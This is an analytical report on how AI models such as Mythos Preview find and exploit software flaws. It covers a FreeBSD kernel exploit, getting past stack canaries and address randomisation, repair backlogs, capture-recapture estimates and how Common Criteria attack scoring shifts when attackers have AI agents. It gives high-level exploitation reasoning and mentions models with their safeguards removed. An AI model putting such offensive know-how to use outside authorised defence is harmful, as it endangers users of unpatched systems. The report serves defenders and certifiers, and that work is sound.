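People can also rely on mitigations that are missing. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the code that FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, uses to share files over a network. The code copied part of an incoming request into a fixed-size space in memory, but its length check allowed about four times as much data as would fit. The flaw let a stranger on the internet take full control of the machine. The model worked without human help after the first request to look for flaws and write exploits.

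A stack canary would normally catch this kind of overflow. FreeBSD's developers had built the kernel with canaries, but in a mode that protects only functions containing arrays of characters. This function stored the data in an array of integers, so the compiler left out the canary. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same address every time, so the attacker did not need a second flaw to locate code in memory. Non-executable memory did not stop the exploit, because it reused instructions already in the kernel.

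Carlini and colleagues say that, from the source code alone, they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable because of the canaries. They learned otherwise only because the model tried to exploit it. A list of the mitigations a product uses is therefore weak evidence that any particular part of it is protected. Maintainers can check a compiled program for functions that lack canaries without needing an exploit.

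The case is poor evidence that AI can defeat mitigations, because the important ones were missing. A security company had also got the weaker Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues say they could publish only the simplest exploits, because maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws behind the others.

### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that mainly add "friction", making an exploit tedious to write, from those that are hard barriers. A human expert might give up after a week of adjusting an attack, but many copies of an AI agent can easily keep trying. Carlini and colleagues expect friction to become considerably less useful, but they count address randomisation and non-executable memory as hard barriers.

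Address randomisation fits this description badly. The same report describes how Mythos Preview repeatedly got past it on Linux by using one flaw to read the kernel's memory and another to write to it. In a further case, the model found that the kernel deliberately gave one of its addresses to ordinary programs, so no memory error was needed to get it.

Address randomisation is a hard barrier only while the addresses stay secret. An attacker has to find a leak to get past it, so its protection depends on how many leaks there are and how easy they are to find. The 291 information leaks from OpenAI's October run may not all reveal useful addresses, but if even a few dozen do, fixing one does not restore the barrier. In code with very few leaks left, randomisation might stop nearly every attack.

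Non-executable memory comes closer to a hard barrier, because it reliably prevents attackers from running instructions from memory meant for data. The FreeBSD exploit and the data-only techniques got around it without doing that. So whether a mitigation is a hard barrier depends partly on the attacker's other options.

AI can weaken both kinds of mitigation. It makes tedious work easier, so mitigations that rely on friction offer less protection. It can also find the extra flaws an attacker must chain together to get past a barrier, though defenders can counter this by finding and repairing those flaws first.

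A browser test of GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how much time some mitigations add. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. Investigators then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's mitigations. Astra adapted its chain to the official version in another 12 hours. Human experts supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The missing mitigations seem to have delayed the attack by half a day, though OpenAI has not named the browser and the test covered only one chain.

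The best evidence that mitigations work comes from Linux in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found a number of memory errors in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. Even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of those remote errors into a working exploit, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layers of defence. The model succeeded only with local attacks, probably because a local user can run programs to look for information leaks and influence how the kernel arranges its memory, while a remote attacker has far fewer ways to do either.

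This failure shows that mitigations on a well-defended system could stop a model that was very good at exploiting flaws. But this record covers only one attacker, and the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the Firefox flaws shows how quickly such a record can become outdated. OpenAI's October run counted only local attacks, so it doesn't show whether a later model could do what Mythos Preview could not.

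### Attackers' use of AI

On 11 May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported the first zero-day exploit by a known attacker that it believed was developed with help from AI. Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*, describes it as a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second login check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

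Google's evidence was the script, which contained long explanatory comments in textbook style and an invented severity score for the flaw, both typical of language models. This is good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, but it doesn't show who found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Rowe nevertheless says that hackers used AI both to find the flaw and to exploit it.

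The attack probably did not have to get past any of the four mitigations, because a login bypass is usually a logic error, while canaries and address randomisation protect against memory errors. Criminals who use AI may prefer logic errors, since they can be exploited without a chain of other flaws.

Attackers may also need less expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The engineers used a model that was not on general sale. Attackers can also skip the search for flaws by starting from ones that maintainers have already published. Out of 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked exploitable and produced working exploits for more than half of those. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able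 to exploit flaws once they are public.

Google also said that groups linked to China and North Korea had shown significant interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities. Since then, the public evidence has been mostly indirect. Enter.co cites Google figures that show monthly vulnerability disclosures rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI tools have almost certainly increased the discovery of zero-days. Both the figures and the assessment concern discovery, and defenders do much of it.

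Google recognised the criminals' script as AI-written partly because they had left the model's comments in it. Other attackers can delete such comments, so one confirmed case gives little idea of how many other zero-days attackers have found or exploited with AI.

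## Whether finding and fixing flaws restores confidence

A maintainer could also search a program with a strong AI model, repair the flaws it finds, and repeat this until the model finds almost nothing. The program would then have a new security record, this time against AI. In the worked example with two searchers, ten units of work by the new searcher would cut the number of flaws it is expected to find in the next unit from 7.1 to about 0.05. Real maintainers can achieve this only if their programs don't contain too many flaws and they can repair the flaws fast enough.

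### Sparse or dense

Long before AI could search for flaws in programs, security researchers disagreed about how many there were. In 2005 Rescorla found no clear decline in reported flaws in three of four operating systems, and questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. Publishing a flaw and its fix gives attackers a way into every machine whose owner doesn't install the fix. That risk is worth taking if attackers would soon have found the same flaw themselves. But if a program has a huge number of flaws, they would probably have found a different one, and the fix prevents few attacks.

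In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair leaves attackers noticeably fewer to find if they are sparse, but makes hardly any difference if they are dense. That same year Dan Geer, a security expert at an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of vulnerabilities tenfold and publish what it bought. His plan could work only if vulnerabilities were sparse enough that the supply might run out.

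Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and repairing eight of them lowers that to 19%. In a program with a thousand flaws, repairing nine hundred still leaves the attacker almost certain to find at least one of the remaining hundred.

Whether finding and fixing flaws restores confidence depends on the attacker as well as the program. Only flaws that an attacker has a realistic chance of finding matter against that attacker, so the same program can have sparse flaws for people and dense ones for an AI system. Repairs that made the program safe enough against people may therefore be far too few against an AI system.

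If different searchers keep finding the same flaws, the supply within their reach is probably limited. Several reports from 2026 suggest that AI searchers find some of the same flaws. Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, tested other leading models in the same set-up as Mythos Preview. These models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but usually failed to combine them into an attack (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex flagged patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that later received catalogue numbers in dnsmasq, a small networking program.

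SiliconANGLE also reports that two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that someone had found with GPT-5.5, and that five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. If all five relied on that flaw, people who enter such contests could find few exploitable flaws in Firefox. But the teams may have withdrawn for other reasons.

Overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find helps defenders, because each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. It doesn't show that few flaws remain for a different kind of searcher to find.

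### Estimating what is left

Capture-recapture, the method that ecologists use to count fish, turns an overlap into an estimate of the total. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws are in both lists, the second search found a share $m/n_1$ of the flaws on the first list. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

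Forescout's November 2026 study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network, has the necessary numbers. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, code scanners and AI agents produced 362 initial findings, which fell to 312 without duplicates, and testing and review confirmed 99 vulnerabilities. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Forescout also had a list of 82 known vulnerabilities for comparison, and the system found 33 of them again. The estimated total is therefore

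$$\frac{82 \times 99}{33} = 246$$

The two lists contain 148 different flaws, which leaves about 98 that neither search found. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the total uncertain by about 50 in either direction.

One assumption is that both searches covered the same code with the same flaws in it. Project Memoria, Forescout's earlier, largely manual investigation, covered only seven of the ten stacks. If all 82 known flaws came from those seven, no flaw that the AI found in the other three could match a known one, and the estimate is too high. For example, if 20 of the 99 flaws the AI found were in the other three stacks, the estimate for the seven would be 82 × 79 / 33, or about 196, with 68 found by neither search.

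The versions of the code searched also matter, because the AI could find an old flaw again only in code that predates the fix. Forescout probably searched some older code, since it reported to developers only the 54 of its 66 new flaws that it believed still affected the latest versions. If any of the 82 were missing from the versions it searched, the overlap was too small and the estimate is again too high.

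The method also assumes that the searches are independent, but these were not. Forescout's researchers used records from earlier investigations to write 32 rules for the code scanners, so the system looked for the kinds of mistakes that people had already found. The Claude models may also have learned about the known flaws from published reports. Both would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

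Even if two searchers never influence each other, their lists will overlap too much for the formula to be accurate if the same flaws are easy for both. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, and each searcher has a 60% chance of finding each of 100 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 200 hard ones. On average, each searcher finds 80 flaws, and 38 of those are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 168 flaws instead of 300, and 46 still unseen instead of 178.

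If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two searchers' chances of finding flaw $i$, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{cov}(p,q)/(\bar p\,\bar q)}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the average chances and the covariance measures how far the searchers favour the same flaws. It is right when the covariance is zero and too low when it is positive, as it usually will be. Flaws that neither searcher could ever find have no effect on the estimate at all. If the example program had another thousand of them, the formula would still give 168.

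Searchers with opposite strengths would have a negative covariance, and the estimate would be too high. Forescout's study shows a little of this. Its system was weaker on design flaws such as predictable numbers, while Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports that people had found nine flaws of that kind in one phase of the project. Separate estimates for memory errors and design flaws would be more reliable than one for both.

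Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 246 is a rough guide at best. A further search could test it. If the estimate is right and another independent searcher also finds 40% of the flaws, about 39 of those it finds should be on neither list. If it found a hundred new ones, the estimate would clearly be too low.

The study also shows that one search is a poor substitute for another. The AI missed 49 of the 82 known flaws, and 66 of the 99 flaws it found were not on the known list. Maintainers who replaced human reviewers with this system would miss many of the flaws that people can find.

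### How fast maintainers repair AI finds

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave companies including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and more than 40 other organisations, access to Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. At that point, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws found with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had only just begun to report many of them.

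The number of discoveries grew quickly. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and by October Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects had added 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws were high or critical in severity. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large, but outsiders can't check flaws in private code.

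Repairs to the open-source projects are easier to track because Anthropic publishes a list. In the table, the May figures come from The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, the June figures from Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, and the November figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

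| 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, high and critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November, all severities | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

Between June and November, fixes more than doubled, but reports more than tripled. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who compiled the November figures, also compared the fixes with the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic said it had found. Maintainers had fixed only 0.6% of them, but nobody has checked most of the candidates, and many may not be vulnerabilities.

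The 4% figure may be too pessimistic. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the list since Garrity's previous analysis in September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with many of them. Some repairs may also be missing from the list. But only 15 flaws were newly marked as fixed in that period, and some of Anthropic's serious reports were still unresolved after 90 days. In May, Anthropic had put the average time to patch a serious flaw at about two weeks, but such an average leaves out every flaw that nobody has patched yet, so it makes maintainers look much faster than they are.

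Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic's own review is also slow. In October, it said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to check the reports.

Organisations with paid security staff can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained five times as many patches as usual.

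The Linux kernel is an open-source project with many paid developers. By the end of OpenAI's ten days of work in October, 61 of the 948 flaws found in the kernel had been fixed and another 43 had patches in preparation, 11% in total. On 8 November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in his weekly update that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", which he thought "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro. If he is right, the backlog of reported flaws was shrinking. But a few days earlier OpenAI had not yet reported all the flaws it had found, according to Help Net Security, and the backlog doesn't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

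Figures for the whole industry are less encouraging. Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, and Google saw a similar rise in the number that attackers exploit, according to ITPro. If defenders usually got to the flaws first, exploitation would probably grow more slowly than disclosure.

### When a repair does not help

Some patches don't work. In DARPA's contest, experts rejected between 16% and 46% of the AI-written patches that had passed automatic checks, depending on the system. If 20 of 100 patches are faulty, maintainers will have removed 80 flaws but recorded 100 as fixed. The other 20 may be more dangerous than before, because attackers can read about them.

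A sound patch may also leave similar flaws nearby. Max Justicz, a hobbyist security researcher, had once found a flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Years after its repair, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find something as bad or worse in the same code. It took two hours to find a severe vulnerability that could let attackers take over servers, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

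Developers also keep adding new flaws. Suppose a program gains $r$ flaws a month, and searchers find and repair a share $a$ of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws then settles at

$$\frac{r}{a}$$

If five new flaws appear each month and developers repair 10% of the existing ones, about 50 remain at any time. If a single thorough scan removed all 50 and the old routine then resumed, the number would climb back to about 35 within a year. Permanently doubling the repair rate would halve the long-run number to 25. Regular scans are therefore worth much more than a single one, and searching each change before release is better still because it lowers $r$.

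Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after a published patch. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI warns that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system should be treated as having full control of it.

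A simple version of Rescorla's argument shows how AI affects whether publishing a patch reduces damage. Suppose a fifth of machines never get the patch, and attackers are certain to exploit the flaw on those machines once it is public. If the flaw stays secret, attackers have to find it themselves, but can then attack every machine. Publishing the patch therefore reduces the expected damage only if attackers had more than a one in five chance of finding the flaw. For comparison, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017 that 15% to 20% of the flaws they studied were found again by someone else within a year.

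AI makes it more likely that others will find the same flaw, which strengthens the case for repairing it. It also makes exploits for published flaws easier to develop, which increases the harm to people who don't update. For software that updates automatically, the gain from repair should be much larger than the harm.

Anthropic has decided that secrecy now offers less protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company says models increasingly find the same vulnerabilities, though the report gives no rate. Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, instead of 45, and will allow more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. The shorter deadline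 may push maintainers to act, but many are already far behind.

Some devices will never get a patch. Forescout's system found seven flaws specific to a discontinued wireless access point, including administrator credentials that nobody can change, and its maker no longer exists. Even when a maker still exists, its customers may not install updates. Two years after Forescout began to disclose the flaws from Project Memoria, the number of exposed devices running vulnerable services had fallen in some cases and risen in others, according to CIO World Asia (2022). Owners can still disconnect such devices from other systems or turn off unneeded services. Forescout recommends both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*.

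### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the end, even if attackers benefit first. It describes Project Glasswing as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. Repairs last, so attackers have to keep finding new flaws. Mozilla goes further and argues that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

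One objection is that defenders need people to fix flaws more than they need help finding them. The Atlantic Council argues that efforts built entirely on finding and disclosing flaws are likely to fail if they ignore whether projects have the means to respond. The repair figures support this for open-source software. Better automatic patching could ease the shortage, but people still have to check the patches.

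Defenders may also have worse access to the tools. Fernholz reports that only thousands of professionals take part in OpenAI's programme for defenders, and that attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. Those models may be weaker than the best restricted ones, but exploiting a flaw that a maintainer has left unrepaired for months doesn't require the best model.

A harder objection is that new models may keep finding serious flaws even where defenders have plenty of staff and early access. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity vulnerabilities, which Mozilla has since fixed. The fall from 271 to 81 may not mean that Firefox was running out of flaws, because the 271 may include less severe ones and the two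 searches may have involved different amounts of effort.

Chrome is a similar case. Google had access to Mythos Preview from the start of Project Glasswing, yet a newer, unreleased Anthropic model later found flaws in Chrome, all rated high or critical, that received 62 catalogue numbers. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that these results come from Anthropic and have not been independently replicated. Some of the flaws may be in code that Google wrote after its earlier searches. If Google traced each flaw to the version that introduced it, it would know how many Mythos Preview had missed.

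## How Common Criteria rates attackers

Buyers who can't judge a program's code or its repairs often rely on a certificate. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. It ties each certificate to an attacker of a certain strength. Evaluators measure that strength in points for factors such as the time and skill an attack needs. These points can be used to calculate how a certificate is affected when the attacker has an AI agent.

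### What a certificate covers

The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of it, that evaluators examine. The product's maker describes it in a security target, a document that lists the threats it faces and its defences against them. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains that the laboratory follows a separate methodology, which sets the minimum work for evaluators. A certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

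Suppose the maker of the invented message server submits the server program for evaluation and lists "ordinary users who try to become administrators" as a threat. The 65-byte message would then count against the product, but a flaw in the underlying operating system would not, even though it could also give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Many certificates state an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. ISO (2022) describes these levels as pre-defined sets of requirements. They cover areas such as design documents, development practices and testing. The vulnerability analysis, the part that deals most directly with attackers, has its own five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Buyers can ask for a high level of one and a middling level of the other. The EU's rules for digital identity wallets, as reproduced by Lexaris, call for EAL4, but for an analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5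 where the wallet's keys need protection.

At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search only public sources for known weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.2 they also draw on their experience of similar products, and at AVA_VAN.3 they follow up parts of the design that look suspicious. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they examine all the design evidence methodically. At every level they then attack the product themselves, acting as an attacker of a specified strength.

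### How evaluators score an attack

When evaluators find a working attack, they add up points for five factors. The values below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has the same content as the 2022 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, according to Common Criteria (2025).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; for two, three, four, five and six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively; longer 19 |
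| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time, one of the factors Common Criteria scores, includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. The factor scores add up to the attack potential, which determines which levels the product can still meet.

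| Score | Attack potential | Levels the product can meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

A certified product may therefore have flaws that evaluators know about but accept, because exploiting them would take a stronger attacker than the certificate covers.

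In May 2026, ISO replaced the 2022 edition of the standard with one that revises the evaluators' tasks. The annex on vulnerability assessment changed from guidance to a formal part of the standard (ISO, 2026).

### The same attack with an AI agent

Suppose the evaluators know of an attack on a program that an expert could find and develop in two months, using only public information, ordinary tools and brief access to the product. A layman with an AI agent then does the same in a day.

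| Factor | Expert alone | Layman with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 (Moderate) | 1 (Basic) |

If the attack rates 14 points, the program can hold a certificate at AVA_VAN.1, 2 or 3, because none of these levels covers a Moderate attacker. It fails all five levels if the rating drops to 1 point, even though the program hasn't changed, because the attack is now within the range that even the lowest level covers.

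This can also happen when the attacker is an expert. An expert whose agent cuts the work from two months to a week scores 8, the same as a layman who still needs two months, and both are rated Basic. Even an expert whose agent only cuts the work to one month scores 11, which is low enough for the product to fail AVA_VAN.3.

The methodology gives 1 point to one of its own example attacks, guessing a four-digit pass number by hand. The terminal allows 60 tries an hour, so finding the right number takes about 42 hours on average. The score should be at least 2 under the points table, because 42 hours is more than a day. The example also treats 1 point as too low to rate, although the Basic band starts at 0. These slips don't affect the verdict, but they suggest that a difference of a point or two means little.

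### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

AI should affect the score for elapsed time most. Evaluators count the time that passes, not the hours of work, so a thousand agents searching for one day score 0, the same as a single agent. A thousand experts would also score 0 for time, but hardly anyone could hire them. AI does not help where the product limits the speed of an attack. An agent at the terminal with the pass number has to wait as long as a human would, unless it finds a way around the limit.

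For expertise, the methodology defines a proficient person as someone familiar with how this type of product behaves, and an expert as someone who also knows the underlying techniques and how to devise new attacks. An AI agent can supply much of this knowledge for software. The methodology already accounts for people with little expertise carrying out attacks using tools that others create and distribute.

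Knowledge of the product matters little for open-source software because it already scores 0. For closed software, the source code may count as sensitive (7 points) or critical (11). If an agent can reconstruct usable source code from the released program, as Anthropic claims for Mythos Preview, the attacker may no longer need the original. An agent still can't deduce a secret that isn't in the program, such as a key the maker keeps in a safe.

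The rating for window of opportunity can change abruptly. Common Criteria gives the example of an attack that needs two weeks against a key that changes every week. This attack is impossible, so it gets no score. If an AI agent cuts the work to a day, the attack becomes possible and may score close to 0. AI doesn't help when the obstacle is a guard at the door, or when the attacker has only one device and is likely to destroy it.

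The AI agent itself may count as equipment. A free model is standard equipment and scores 0. Hundreds of linked computers count as specialised equipment and score 4. Tools that are very expensive or whose distribution is restricted can count as bespoke and score 7. If a restricted model counts as bespoke, a layman who uses it for a day would score 8 instead of 1, which is still Basic. The 7 points would disappear if somebody released an equally good model for free.

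Cost probably still keeps some criminals away from the best models. BSI told a German newspaper that high computing requirements had so far limited criminals' access, but that it expected this barrier to fall (Towfigh Nia, 2026, *German authorities warn of rise in AI-powered cyberattacks*).

Physical attacks keep most of their points even if AI reduces the time and expertise they require. Suppose an attack on a sealed device takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) and requires restricted information (3), dozens of sample devices (4) and a specially built laser (7). The total is 24, which is rated High. If AI removed every point for time and expertise, 14 would remain, so the device could keep a certificate at AVA_VAN.3. In practice AI would remove fewer points, because someone has to operate the laser.

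Certification at AVA_VAN.4 and 5 is widespread in only two technical domains, one being smartcards and similar devices, according to the European Commission (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate scoring rules for these devices in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). The scoring factors include access to the device and to samples whose secrets the attacker already knows. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers other hardware and also scores samples and tools.

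Smartcard evaluators also give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it on another card. A comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives at most 6 points for the time to find an attack and 10 for the time to repeat it. If an agent only sped up the search, a smartcard would therefore lose fewer points than a program rated under the general table. Repeating an attack on ordinary software may only require running a script. But smartcards contain software too, and GlobalPlatform's list of matters that need work includes attacks in several parts and how to evaluate software alone.

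Evaluators leave weaknesses in encryption algorithms out of this analysis, so an AI that broke an algorithm would not change the score. Claudia Plattner, the head of BSI, said in December 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that standard encryption had become weaker in practice (Cyprus Mail's *German cyber chief warns firms, state ill-prepared for AI attacks* (2026)).

Motivation gets no points in the table, but it affects which level a maker chooses. Under the methodology, a maker can assume that skilled attackers won't use their skill on something of little value to them. With AI agents, attacking minor products takes less effort, so a maker who chose a low level because they expected nobody to bother may have chosen too low.

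### How far novices have got

The layman in the worked example is invented, but there is some evidence that real laymen can find flaws with AI. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, published in November, Otto (2026), a cybersecurity reporter with no coding experience, described how he found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose his target, WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations.

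The AI told Otto to search the add-on's code for a label whose meaning he didn't know, and he did. The AI then explained how WordPress uses a token to check that a request comes from the intended page. The flaw he found lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. An outside company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the flaw received a catalogue number.

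An evaluator would probably give this attack 0 for everything except opportunity, since an administrator has to be tricked. But the attack would probably have been rated Basic without AI as well. The flaw is a well-known kind, and a person familiar with WordPress might have found it in a few days, which would add only about 4 points. Otto also avoided software like Linux that thousands of researchers examine. His find is good evidence that a layman can now do some of a proficient person's work, but weak evidence that a layman can do an expert's.

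The Anthropic engineers without security training who woke up to a working exploit come closer to that, because a remote takeover is usually harder than the attack Otto found. But professional engineers at an AI company are not typical laymen, so a cautious evaluator might rate them proficient (3 points). Their restricted model might count as bespoke equipment (7). With 1 point for easy access, the attack would score 11, which is Enhanced-Basic and would not invalidate certificates at AVA_VAN.1 and 2.

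Carlini and colleagues don't name the programs or say how often such overnight attempts failed. Without knowing which programs they were, nobody can work out what the same attacks would have scored for a human expert, or how many points AI removed.

### How certificates age

The EU runs its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The regulation limits how long certificates are valid and provides for their review and withdrawal. EUCC uses the same five AVA_VAN levels (European Commission), so an attack whose point score falls can undermine an EUCC certificate like any other.

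A later amendment covers nearly this situation. According to the European Commission, changes in the threats to a product can require a reassessment even if the product itself has not changed. If it passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

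Evaluators can't reassess a product just by adding up the old points again, because they don't record every attack they would have considered too hard. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, states that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators report remaining flaws only from the next band up, Enhanced-Basic. The attack in the worked example scored 14, so it would not appear in the report on a product with an AVA_VAN.2 certificate. If AI turns such attacks into Basic ones, evaluators would have to search the product again, because nobody has a list of them.

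Evaluators can also score only the flaws they find. Earlier reviewers had never noticed most of the old flaws that AI systems found in 2026. If evaluators had missed a similar flaw in a certified product, the certificate would have been wrong from the start, however many points the flaw deserved.

Repairs cause a further problem because the certificate applies to the version the laboratory evaluated. Once a maker fixes dozens of flaws found by AI, it is soon selling a different version, while the flaws remain in the certified version that some customers keep using. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard or impossible to update, while makers of connected devices often patch them regularly. The programme of the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference in Rome included talks on managing patches and on monitoring products after certification (ICCC (2026)).

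### What certifiers have said about AI attackers

In its 2026 annual report, BSI described the change in terms close to those of the points table. It wrote that exploiting vulnerabilities used to require specialist knowledge and a certain amount of time, and that attacks were becoming faster, cheaper and better targeted. Specialist knowledge and time account for 13 of the 14 points in the worked example. But press coverage such as HotNews' *Germania ridică aproape de „critic” nivelul de amenințare la adresa sistemelor IT* (2026) doesn't report any conclusion about certificates.

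In March 2026, Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity officer, said that threats were changing faster than existing certification and detection frameworks could respond, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU Cyber Resilience Will Reshape Global Product Security Standards* (2026). He was speaking about AI in attacks generally, including attacks that deceive people, not about how evaluators score software flaws.

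The people who maintain the standard are also working on AI, but some of that work concerns products that contain AI rather than AI attackers. The Common Criteria Users Forum lists a project on how to apply attack potential to deep-learning technology (CCUF (2026)), and the French agency ANSSI was due to present at the Rome conference a proposal on evaluating products that contain AI. Other talks there may have dealt with AI attackers. One by an official of Italy's certification body was called "Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era".

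ENISA, BSI, ANSSI, NIST and the Common Criteria bodies do not appear to have publicly stated how to score an attacker with an AI agent, though working groups may have discussed the question.

### Can certifiers recalibrate the scale?

Evaluators rate the effort an attack takes, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Defenders of the method can therefore argue that AI only changes its inputs and doesn't refute it. The Common Criteria methodology describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows certification bodies to adjust them for particular technologies, and smartcards already have their own table of values.

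The simplest change would be for evaluators to assume that every attacker has an AI agent and score attacks accordingly, using the existing table. This would be honest, but many attacks on software might then score below 10. A product that fails to resist any one of them fails all five levels, so the levels would no longer separate well-defended software from the rest.

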